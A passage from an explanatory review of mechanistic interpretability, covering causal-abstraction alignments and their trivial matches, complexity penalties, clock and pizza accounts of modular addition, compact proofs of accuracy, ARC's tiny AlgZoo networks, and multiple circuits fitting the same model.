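which we can convert back with *c* = *w* and *s* = *u* − *w*. Align the algorithm's carry variable with *u*. For 17 + 25 = 42, both *u* and *w* are 1, and for 30 + 47, both are 0. Copying *u* from the second sum into the first gives *u* = 0 and *w* = 1, so *s* becomes −1 and the answer falls to 32. The algorithm predicts the same result. Every other swap succeeds too, although the network never uses *c* to compute a sum.

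The paper proves that an invertible linear alignment of this kind exists if inputs with the same feature value are close enough together along the first direction, relative to their distance from the point where the second direction changes the output. It also proves a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers then looked for such matches in real models. They found no good alignment with the carry using rotations alone in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. When they followed the rotation with a free linear map on just two coordinates, they could control the carry. But deleting those two coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random coordinates gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. If the model had relied on the two chosen coordinates for the carry, deleting them should have made many sums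 wrong. This is strong evidence against the match but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. It also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, since the model might store one non-linearly.

Similar alignments let the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. In Pythia-1B, another alignment produced the false link between a subject's gender and the verb's number with no added neurons.

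*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit in its definition of a representation, allowing only linear maps that do not make any vector longer. The limit on length would exclude alignments that greatly amplify a small difference between inputs, but it would not exclude every false match, because a rotation can produce one without changing any vector's length. Researchers who use only linear alignments therefore still need to check that the network uses the directions they find.

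### Charging for complexity

Another remedy is to count the length of the whole account, including the alignment. The table below compares several exact accounts of a network that always adds correctly. The last row assumes that the network stores X + Y in a linear subspace.

| Account | Length of the algorithm | Length of the alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | every weight | none |
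| Lookup table | 1,000 rows | none |
| Add all three numbers at once | one line | none |
| X + Y, then add Z, with the alignment from the proof | two lines | a vector for each of 999,000 mixed pairs |
| X + Y, then add Z, with a learned subspace | two lines | a few directions of up to 4,608 numbers each |

The alignment from the proof needs almost a thousand times as many entries as a lookup table for the whole task. A penalty for length would therefore rule out the alignment, along with the table and the network itself, but it would favour the trivial model, which is the shortest account. The penalty only works if the account must also describe intermediate steps.

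It also requires a way to measure length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length into an objective part, for describing how the network breaks down into components, and a subjective part, for connecting the components to concepts a person understands. The paper argues that there is no universal measure of an explanation's complexity, because complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. For example, "the carry" is a short description only for someone who already knows how to add on paper.

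Researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute the quantity itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed solutions included testing how much a probe could memorise and plotting its accuracy against its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the probing literature never settled the matter, and causal abstraction now has the same problem. A penalty for length can rule out extreme cases like the 999,000 vectors, but it doesn't clearly show which account is better when one has a slightly longer alignment and a slightly higher score.

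### Testing on new inputs

A useful test on new inputs has to change something that a false account might depend on. In the experiment with separate names, the alignment for the random model worked on new sentences but not on new names. On the equality task, new inputs of the same kind were not enough either, because the alignment for the random network still scored over 80% on them.

Geiger and colleagues consider generalisation central to explanation. In their view, an algorithm explains more if it still applies to inputs that were not used to find it. They cite other researchers' experiments in which linear alignments helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

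This remedy assumes that people agree on which new inputs belong to the task. If a network fails on lira, its algorithm for comparing prices may be wrong, or the account may not be meant to cover lira. Generalising to new names also shows only that the alignment doesn't depend on particular names. The trained Pythia model may still not use the proposed variable, because a reversible network could have learned a general rule of its own.

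### Rocks, walls and computers

Philosophers had a similar debate long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules). A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, one can define "A" as the rock's first or third state and "B" as its second or fourth, so that the rock goes through the same sequence. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by the same standard, a wall runs a word processor.

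David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that, to implement a computation, a physical system must behave correctly even in states that did not occur, not just pass through the right sequence once. The parts of the computation must also correspond to separate parts of the system, with the same causal relations between them. Putnam's rock fails both conditions, which interchange interventions test for.

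Geiger and colleagues note that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument, because it satisfies causal requirements of this kind. They respond by separating implementation from explanation. On their view, a network implements every algorithm that is a distributed abstraction of it, no matter what translation is needed. Even a contrived translation lets researchers control the network by changing one of the algorithm's variables at a time. But the algorithm may still be a poor explanation if it doesn't help predict what the network will do on new inputs or after more training.

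They illustrate the difference with two circuits for the equality task. One compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. The other compares the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, so it never compares the second pair on its own. Its two internal values together still determine whether the second pair is equal, so a translation can recover the missing variable. Intervening on the translated variables is awkward, because setting the first comparison to "equal" means fixing that value and also replacing the rule for the final answer with one that uses only the second pair. By their definition the second circuit implements the algorithm, although they accept that many people would deny it.

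This definition is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask which algorithm a network uses, because with unrestricted translations the network counts as using every algorithm. The promise of control is also less impressive than it sounds. The proof requires someone to have already worked out the algorithm's answer to every swap and built those answers into the alignment. A person who had those answers could control the network without learning how it normally works.

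Geiger and colleagues also play down the practical threat, writing that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required alignments even with multi-layer reversible networks. This is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object; some of the other algorithms matched even random networks. But Geiger and colleagues' point about explanation does not depend on this claim. Like the experiment with separate names, it leads to the requirement that an account should keep working on inputs not used to find it.

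### The question that remains

To rule out trivial matches, researchers should require that the algorithm be much shorter than the network or a table of its outputs, and that an experiment could refute its description of the intermediate steps. They should also restrict the alignment before they see the score, and check that the network uses the activations they matched to the algorithm. A perfect match is then no longer guaranteed, and researchers need experiments to find out whether a trained network has one. Small networks are the best place to start, because researchers can sometimes test every input.

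## Small networks and how completely one algorithm describes them

### Networks built to match

Researchers can guarantee that a network matches an algorithm by building the network from it. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a program into transformer weights. Its users know which activations hold each of the program's variables, because the compiler put them there.

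A network can also be trained to match an algorithm. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training. Unlike DAS, which learns the alignment, this method keeps the alignment fixed and uses gradient descent to change the network's weights until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

Such networks prove that a transformer can follow a simple algorithm, so the architecture doesn't rule out a complete account. Researchers can also use them to test their methods against a known right answer, as in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. But they are weak evidence about what ordinary training produces, because it rewards only correct outputs. A network trained that way may reach the right answers by mixing several methods, or with arithmetic that no short program would contain.

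### Programs recovered from trained networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked in the opposite direction from Tracr and tried to turn trained networks into programs. They used recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their automated method, MIPS, takes four steps:

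1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and treats each cluster as a single value, such as a pair of bits or whole numbers.
4. It looks for a short formula that leads from each value and input to the next value, and writes the result as a Python program.

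In a network that adds binary numbers, for example, the hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. A person adding on paper keeps track of the same two things.

MIPS produced a program with perfect accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. These programs are good candidates for exact abstractions, because their variables come from the hidden states and their rules describe how one state leads to the next. However, Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program's outputs were correct, which is a weaker test than swapping internal values. They also left out tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, and they chose the smallest network that worked, which makes a simple account more likely. Even under these favourable conditions, MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks.

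### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have tried hardest to fully describe networks that do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Many of the studies use a modulus of 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11, the remainder when 70 is divided by 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

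Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 how a one-layer transformer does this task, and their account became known as the clock. The network places each number on a circle, so that the number *a* becomes the point (cos *ka*, sin *ka*). Here *k* = 2π*f*/59, and the frequency *f* is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 58 wind around the circle. Adding the angles of *a* and *b* gives the angle of their sum, and anything beyond 59 drops out because it completes whole turns. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to

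$$\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. With *f* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994, only 0.006 less. Adding the scores from a second frequency widens the gap. With frequencies 1 and 17, the right answer totals 2, and the next-highest total is 1.73, for an answer that is off by 7.

Adding angles requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*:

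$$\cos k(a+b) = \cos ka\,\cos kb - \sin ka\,\sin kb$$

Attention can do this multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens without it. They trained networks whose attention was constant and found a different method, which they called the pizza. These networks average the points for *a* and *b*, which takes only addition, and work out the answer from the midpoint. The scores are then proportional to

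$$\left|\cos\big(k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For *k* = 2π/59, if *a* = *b*, the two points coincide and the factor is 1. If *a* − *b* = 29, the points lie almost opposite each other, so the midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is cos(29π/59), or about 0.027. The right answer still has the highest score, but its lead over its neighbour shrinks from 0.006 to 0.00015. Almost any small error elsewhere in the network could reverse the order, so this frequency is of little use for such pairs and the network needs other frequencies to distinguish the right answer.

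The main pizza network in the study used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table shows the extra factor for each of them.

| *a* − *b* | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 29 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Each frequency fails on certain inputs, which at least one of the others handles. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%. A correct account of this network must therefore include several copies of the same procedure and how their scores add up.

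### One algorithm or two

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks can learn different algorithms from the same data, and that small changes in width or attention determine which one they learn. Some of their networks ran several imperfect copies of the "Pizza" algorithm for modular addition in parallel, and others did not represent numbers as points on a circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only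 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and cannot be factored in this way.

The approximate version replaces exact remainders with closeness on a circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order. With frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than two full turns of 59. With frequency 3, they differ by 20. If the right answer is 10, the five numbers nearest to it, including 10 itself, are:

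- 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24 with frequency 17;
- 29, 49, 10, 30 and 50 with frequency 3.

Again, only 10 is on both lists. Real neurons respond most strongly to numbers in the middle of such a set and more weakly towards its edges, without a sharp cut-off. The output layer adds up their responses.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score. Networks that learn how to represent each number typically use three to seven frequencies. The researchers also trained networks with one to four layers under a wide range of settings, and found that replacing the neurons' inputs with the best-fitting sine waves did not reduce accuracy.

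Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithm has to specify. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The general description "find the number that is close to the answer on every circle" fits both the clock and the pizza. A more detailed account could include an intermediate variable for the midpoint's distance from the centre. Copying that variable's value from a pair with *a* = *b* into a run with *a* − *b* = 29 should make the scores from frequency 1 almost forty times larger in a pizza network but change nothing in a clock network. The general description covers more networks, but it can't be a complete description of either kind because it doesn't predict the effect of this swap.

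McCracken and colleagues also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why adding a layer makes networks settle on a few frequencies instead of using all of them. They think a full understanding of the task requires answering the first question.

Much of the same team later made the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each of those two published networks, more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to all the neurons with a given frequency lay in a flat disc, the shape that averaging two points on a circle produces.

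If they are right, researchers attributed the wrong algorithm to the standard example of a fully understood network. But they compared the shapes of representations, which shows less about what a network uses than an intervention would. Zhong and colleagues had also measured a clear difference between the two networks. On a scale from 0, where *a* − *b* completely determines the right answer's score, to 1, where it has no influence, the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85. The two networks may process their inputs similarly at first and differ later. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still presents the clock's formula as the computation that earlier research derived.

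### Inside the remaining layer

The midpoint of *a* and *b* points in the direction of half their combined angle, so a pizza network has to double this angle before it can score the answers. It does this with a layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input, which amounts to describing that part of the network with a lookup table. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how the neurons double the angle.

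Each neuron computes a cosine wave with its own offset, or phase, φ, and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. It then adds to the score of every answer *c* in proportion to another cosine wave, whose phase is 2φ. In the trained network, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, which is the usual way to estimate an integral. The integral in question is

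$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

With infinitely many neurons, the layer would produce this score exactly, multiplied by the pizza's extra factor. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely has 512 neurons and four frequencies, and its sums differ from the integrals by 3% to 5%. The researchers also derived an upper limit on this error without running the network on every input. The limit was 48% to 70%, more than ten times the actual error. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

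The account fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron examined. In those 100 networks, all the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The study also explained an odd observation. The scores of this supposed pizza network fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's. The clock formula accounts for 98% of their variation, and the pizza formula for 86%. The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at double their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

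$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

For *k* = 2π/59 and *a* − *b* = 29, the first part of this term is 0.999. The weaker wave therefore helps the right answer most where the pizza's own factor is close to zero. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the network used the clock algorithm, but isolating a single circle would have removed the correction and shown a nearly perfect match to the pizza algorithm.

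In 2026 researchers came closer to an exact formula, although only for an idealised network. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, claim a "full mechanistic interpretation" of networks with two layers. They used a modulus of 23, trained on all the inputs and found that the 512 neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's contribution contains the clock's score plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase. If the phases balance exactly and the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, most of the unwanted terms cancel, and the score of an answer *c* is proportional to

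$$-1+\tfrac{23}{2}\,[c=a+b]+\tfrac{23}{4}\,[c=2a]+\tfrac{23}{4}\,[c=2b]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo 23 and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The numbers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, each score 4.75, and every other number scores −1. The description "the network adds the two numbers" correctly predicts the top answer, but not that 6 and 10 come next.

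The idealisation seems reasonable, because the trained network kept its perfect accuracy when He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring. When they used cubing instead, accuracy dropped to about 4%, roughly the same as guessing. The formula is still exact only for the idealised network. Similarly, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with cosine weights and random phases gives the right sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same patterns of frequencies and phases in networks trained on a generalised form of the task.

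### Proofs as a test of completeness

All these accounts leave some error, and it isn't obvious how much is too much. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests a strict test. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. If their account doesn't cover some part of the network, they have to assume that this part reduces accuracy as much as it could. A good account therefore yields a short proof that guarantees high accuracy.

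They tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In the algorithm, the network attends more to larger numbers, with each step up in size multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copies the number that received the most. The table gives average results for four of their proofs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
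|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the link between a number's size and its attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proofs that use more of the account are much shorter, but their guarantees are weaker. The real accuracy is 99.9% throughout, so only the part that the account can explain falls. A low figure can also come from a clumsy proof. The proofs in the last two rows rely on much the same account, but better algebra doubles the guarantee.

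Gross and colleagues trace much of the loss to what they call structureless noise. The attention scores depend on a product of several matrices. This product is very close to a simple pattern, with one component about 600 times as strong as the next. Each matrix is also close to a simple pattern but has a small remainder. A proof that simplifies the matrices one by one must assume that the remainders reinforce each other, which makes the guarantee useless, although they don't do so in the actual network. The researchers speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, part of the reason a network works may have no short description, even when its main algorithm does.

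In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to compare rival accounts of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Chughtai and colleagues had explained networks of this type in terms of matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues in terms of cosets, which are blocks of related rearrangements that a neuron responds to in the same way. Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that combines the two, in which each rearrangement shuffles a small set of vectors stored in the weights and there is a neuron for every pair of these vectors.

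The proof compares the real network with an idealised one that follows the account exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. Because the idealised network is symmetric, one run gives the lead for all 14,400 inputs.

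All 100 networks in the experiment were perfectly accurate. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for roughly half, with an average of 50.4%. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the account. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others a vector that should have been the same throughout the circuit varied. Excluding networks with either problem raised the average guarantee to 91.7%. The researchers say they understand roughly half of the networks.

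The coset account does poorly in this comparison, although it describes a real property of the neurons. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an account, but Wu and colleagues accept that a weak one is not strong evidence against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be needlessly pessimistic. Interventions were less informative here. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues found similar results when they ran the same interventions on a network that the account cannot describe.

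### Fewer than 1,500 weights

*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of even smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or adjustable weights. Each network does a simple task. ARC's researchers have spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest they studied in depth has 432, and they have not been able to understand it fully.

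For them, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of trying it on examples. This standard differs from exact abstraction. They judge an estimate by two tests. The practical test is whether it comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, defines full understanding. It counts, in bits, everything about the explanation and the network's accuracy that looks like a coincidence. For example, a yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the weights.

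ARC's smallest example has 10 parameters and two neurons, and takes only two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. A hand-built version does this task perfectly. Given 3 and then 5, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. At the second, one neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2, and the other computes 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output layer subtracts one neuron's value from the other's, giving the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2. The first position correctly scores higher, since 3 is the smaller number. In general, the network computes the difference between the two numbers and uses its sign to identify the smaller one.

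The trained network does almost the same thing. Its output is a weighted difference of the two numbers, with different weights in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the weights can't cause a mistake. In the other two, the weights should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network is wrong when the numbers are extremely close. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

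The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights;
- 4 for finding that the weighted difference leans the right way in four regions;
- 22 for the near-equality in the other two.

ARC considers it plausible that training needed about this much selection, so it regards the network as fully understood. The rule "compare the two numbers" does not account for the network's errors, so a complete description must also include the small flaw in how the network carries out the rule.

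Checking one region at a time stops working as networks grow, because the number of regions rises exponentially with sequence length. The 32-parameter network reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks it required, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. They are less certain that this explanation meets the stricter standard.

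The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found what five of the neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Others also track the largest number with one position left out, usually after subtracting the latest input. This suggested an algorithm that uses all ten such quantities, and a network ARC built by hand to run it is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons rather than 16, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The other 11 neurons in the trained network are mostly densely connected, and the errors in the approximations grow as the analysis includes more of these neurons. The algorithm and the partial account of the trained network therefore do not explain its 95.3% accuracy.

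This standard doesn't settle whether a single algorithm describes the network. An estimate of accuracy could be excellent without using any variable a person would recognise, and ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. An exact abstraction with a few clear variables would still be useful, because researchers could calculate the accuracy from something much simpler than the network. Nobody at ARC has found one for the 432-parameter network. Outside researchers who took up the challenge have described more of its neurons, and one reported getting close to an estimate. According to *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026), matching the accuracy of sampling can still be surprisingly difficult, even for networks with only dozens to hundreds of parameters.

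## When several different algorithms fit perfectly

Even if an algorithm matches a network perfectly, another might match it just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, so it doesn't identify *x*. Adding *x* − *y* = 2 leaves only *x* = 6.

With no limits on the alignment, researchers can match a network to any algorithm for its task. But different algorithms can also fit perfectly when each variable corresponds to just a few neurons, so the problem doesn't depend on contrived alignments.

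### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example was a network that learned XOR (exclusive-or), and they searched it for explanations in two ways.

One search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, it found 159 perfect minimal mappings. A mapping is perfect if every interchange intervention gives the predicted output, and minimal if no neuron can be left out.

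The other search started from the network and found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of its parts that reproduce its behaviour on their own. The researchers then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and counted the interpretations that fit. There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

A single circuit can have many readings because each neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. If a neuron's activation is always either 0.2 or 3.1, either value could stand for "true", and swapping them changes which gate the neuron seems to compute. If a gate never receives two true inputs, "or" and "xor" describe it equally well. These choices multiply, so six neurons with three independent readings each would give 729 combinations.

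The median number of mappings rose steeply with network size, from 8 in the smallest networks studied to 3,700 in the largest, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. The counts fell when a network learned several tasks at once, up to four, perhaps because the same neurons were used for every task and so had fewer possible roles. Méloux and colleagues also examined a more realistic case, a network that classifies handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

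### Whether the explanations conflict

In this study, an explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Two explanations are incompatible if they differ in either respect. This definition is broad because it counts two ways of writing the same formula as incompatible.

Some of the rival algorithms are restatements of each other. The two simplest formulas in the XOR experiment use the same neurons and differ only by De Morgan's laws, under which "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Replacing one with the other changes the notation but none of the predictions. Other rivals use different neurons, so they need a closer look.

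XOR can also be computed in ways that are not restatements of each other. The "either but not both" formula uses

$$U = A \text{ or } B, \qquad V = A \text{ and } B, \qquad O = U \text{ and not } V$$

while the "one without the other" formula uses

$$W = A \text{ and not } B, \qquad Z = B \text{ and not } A, \qquad O = W \text{ or } Z$$

No relabelling turns U and V into W and Z, yet both formulas can match the same network. Suppose its first layer has three neurons, which hold U, V and a copy of A, and its second layer has two. One second-layer neuron computes W as "A and U and not V", the other computes Z as "U and not V and not A", and the output is true if W or Z is true.

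| A, B | U | V | Copy of A | W | Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every swap of U, V or both gives the output that "either but not both" predicts, because the second layer only splits "U and not V" into a case where A is true and a case where it is false. Every swap of W, Z or both gives the output that "one without the other" predicts. Both accounts are therefore exact under interchange interventions. One describes the first layer and the other describes the second, so they conflict only if someone presents either formula as a complete description of the network.

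Two algorithms that pass every test must predict the same output for any tested intervention that both cover, because the network gives only one output. Their predictions can still differ for untested interventions, such as setting both inputs to true at a gate that could be either "or" or "xor".

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers have found many circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 names the person who receives an object. They searched for small sets of connections that can do the task with all others set to zero, and penalised reuse of connections the search had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every example right but shared only 96. Together, 20 circuits used 7,382 different connections,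 of which only 11 appeared in all 20.

Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating a circuit they find as the only mechanism for a task. But the evidence that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms is weaker than the small overlap between circuits suggests. A circuit passed if it gave the right name a higher probability than the one alternative. The search also selected connections for how well they did this with the rest of the model switched off. A circuit that works under these conditions may not carry out the task when the whole model is running.

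Different circuits can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Some circuits came from sequences of common words and others from sequences of rarer ones. Their connections differed, but connections also differed between repeated searches with equally common words. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values were also interchangeable when copied between runs with common and rare words.

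To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests distinguished the two computations. They may still have missed slight specialisation in the Pythia models, because the smallest difference in accuracy they could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Even so, the result is good evidence that a search can return many circuits for a single algorithm.

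Several apparent mechanisms can also arise when neurons' effects add up and a test only checks whether the total passes a threshold, because different groups of neurons may each pass it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, including a riddle about *The Lion King* that requires a model to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character?" usually changed the model's answer from the final one (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

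These subsets can each suffice without being rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.8 and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Any four neurons can then reverse the order, so the 12 contain three separate groups that each suffice. If the lead is 3.8, reversing the order takes eight neurons, and 12 neurons can't contain two separate groups of eight. The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is tentative.

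### When two algorithms count as the same

Researchers need a definition of equivalence to decide which differences between algorithms matter. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls a network an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm describes it. Under the paper's definition of interpretive equivalence, two algorithms are equivalent if all their implementations are equivalent, so any network described by one must also be described by the other.

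Two formulas that differ only by De Morgan's laws are equivalent in this sense. "Either but not both" and "one without the other" are not equivalent, even though both match the five-neuron network above. A network whose only hidden layer holds just W and Z implements "one without the other". Its hidden activations are the same for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), but V differs between those inputs, so no alignment can recover V from the activations. The two formulas therefore share some implementations but not all. This is how the paper interprets the multiple explanations that Méloux and colleagues found.

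Nobody can check every implementation of an algorithm. The paper instead introduces an algorithm called Congruity, which compares two networks as follows:

1. It alters parts of network 1 that have no effect on the task. This creates a variant that should run the same algorithm.
2. It measures how well a linear map can convert network 1's activations into the variant's, and into network 2's.
3. It scores 1 if the variant is at least as close to network 1 as network 2 is, and 0 otherwise.
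4. It does the same with the two networks' roles reversed, repeats the whole procedure *n* times, and adds the scores to get *s*.

The result is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks share an algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so *s*/*n* and the congruity are then both about 1. If the variant is always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and the congruity is 0.

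The researchers first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates, and produced 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms. In pretrained models that had to name the person receiving an object, average congruity was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

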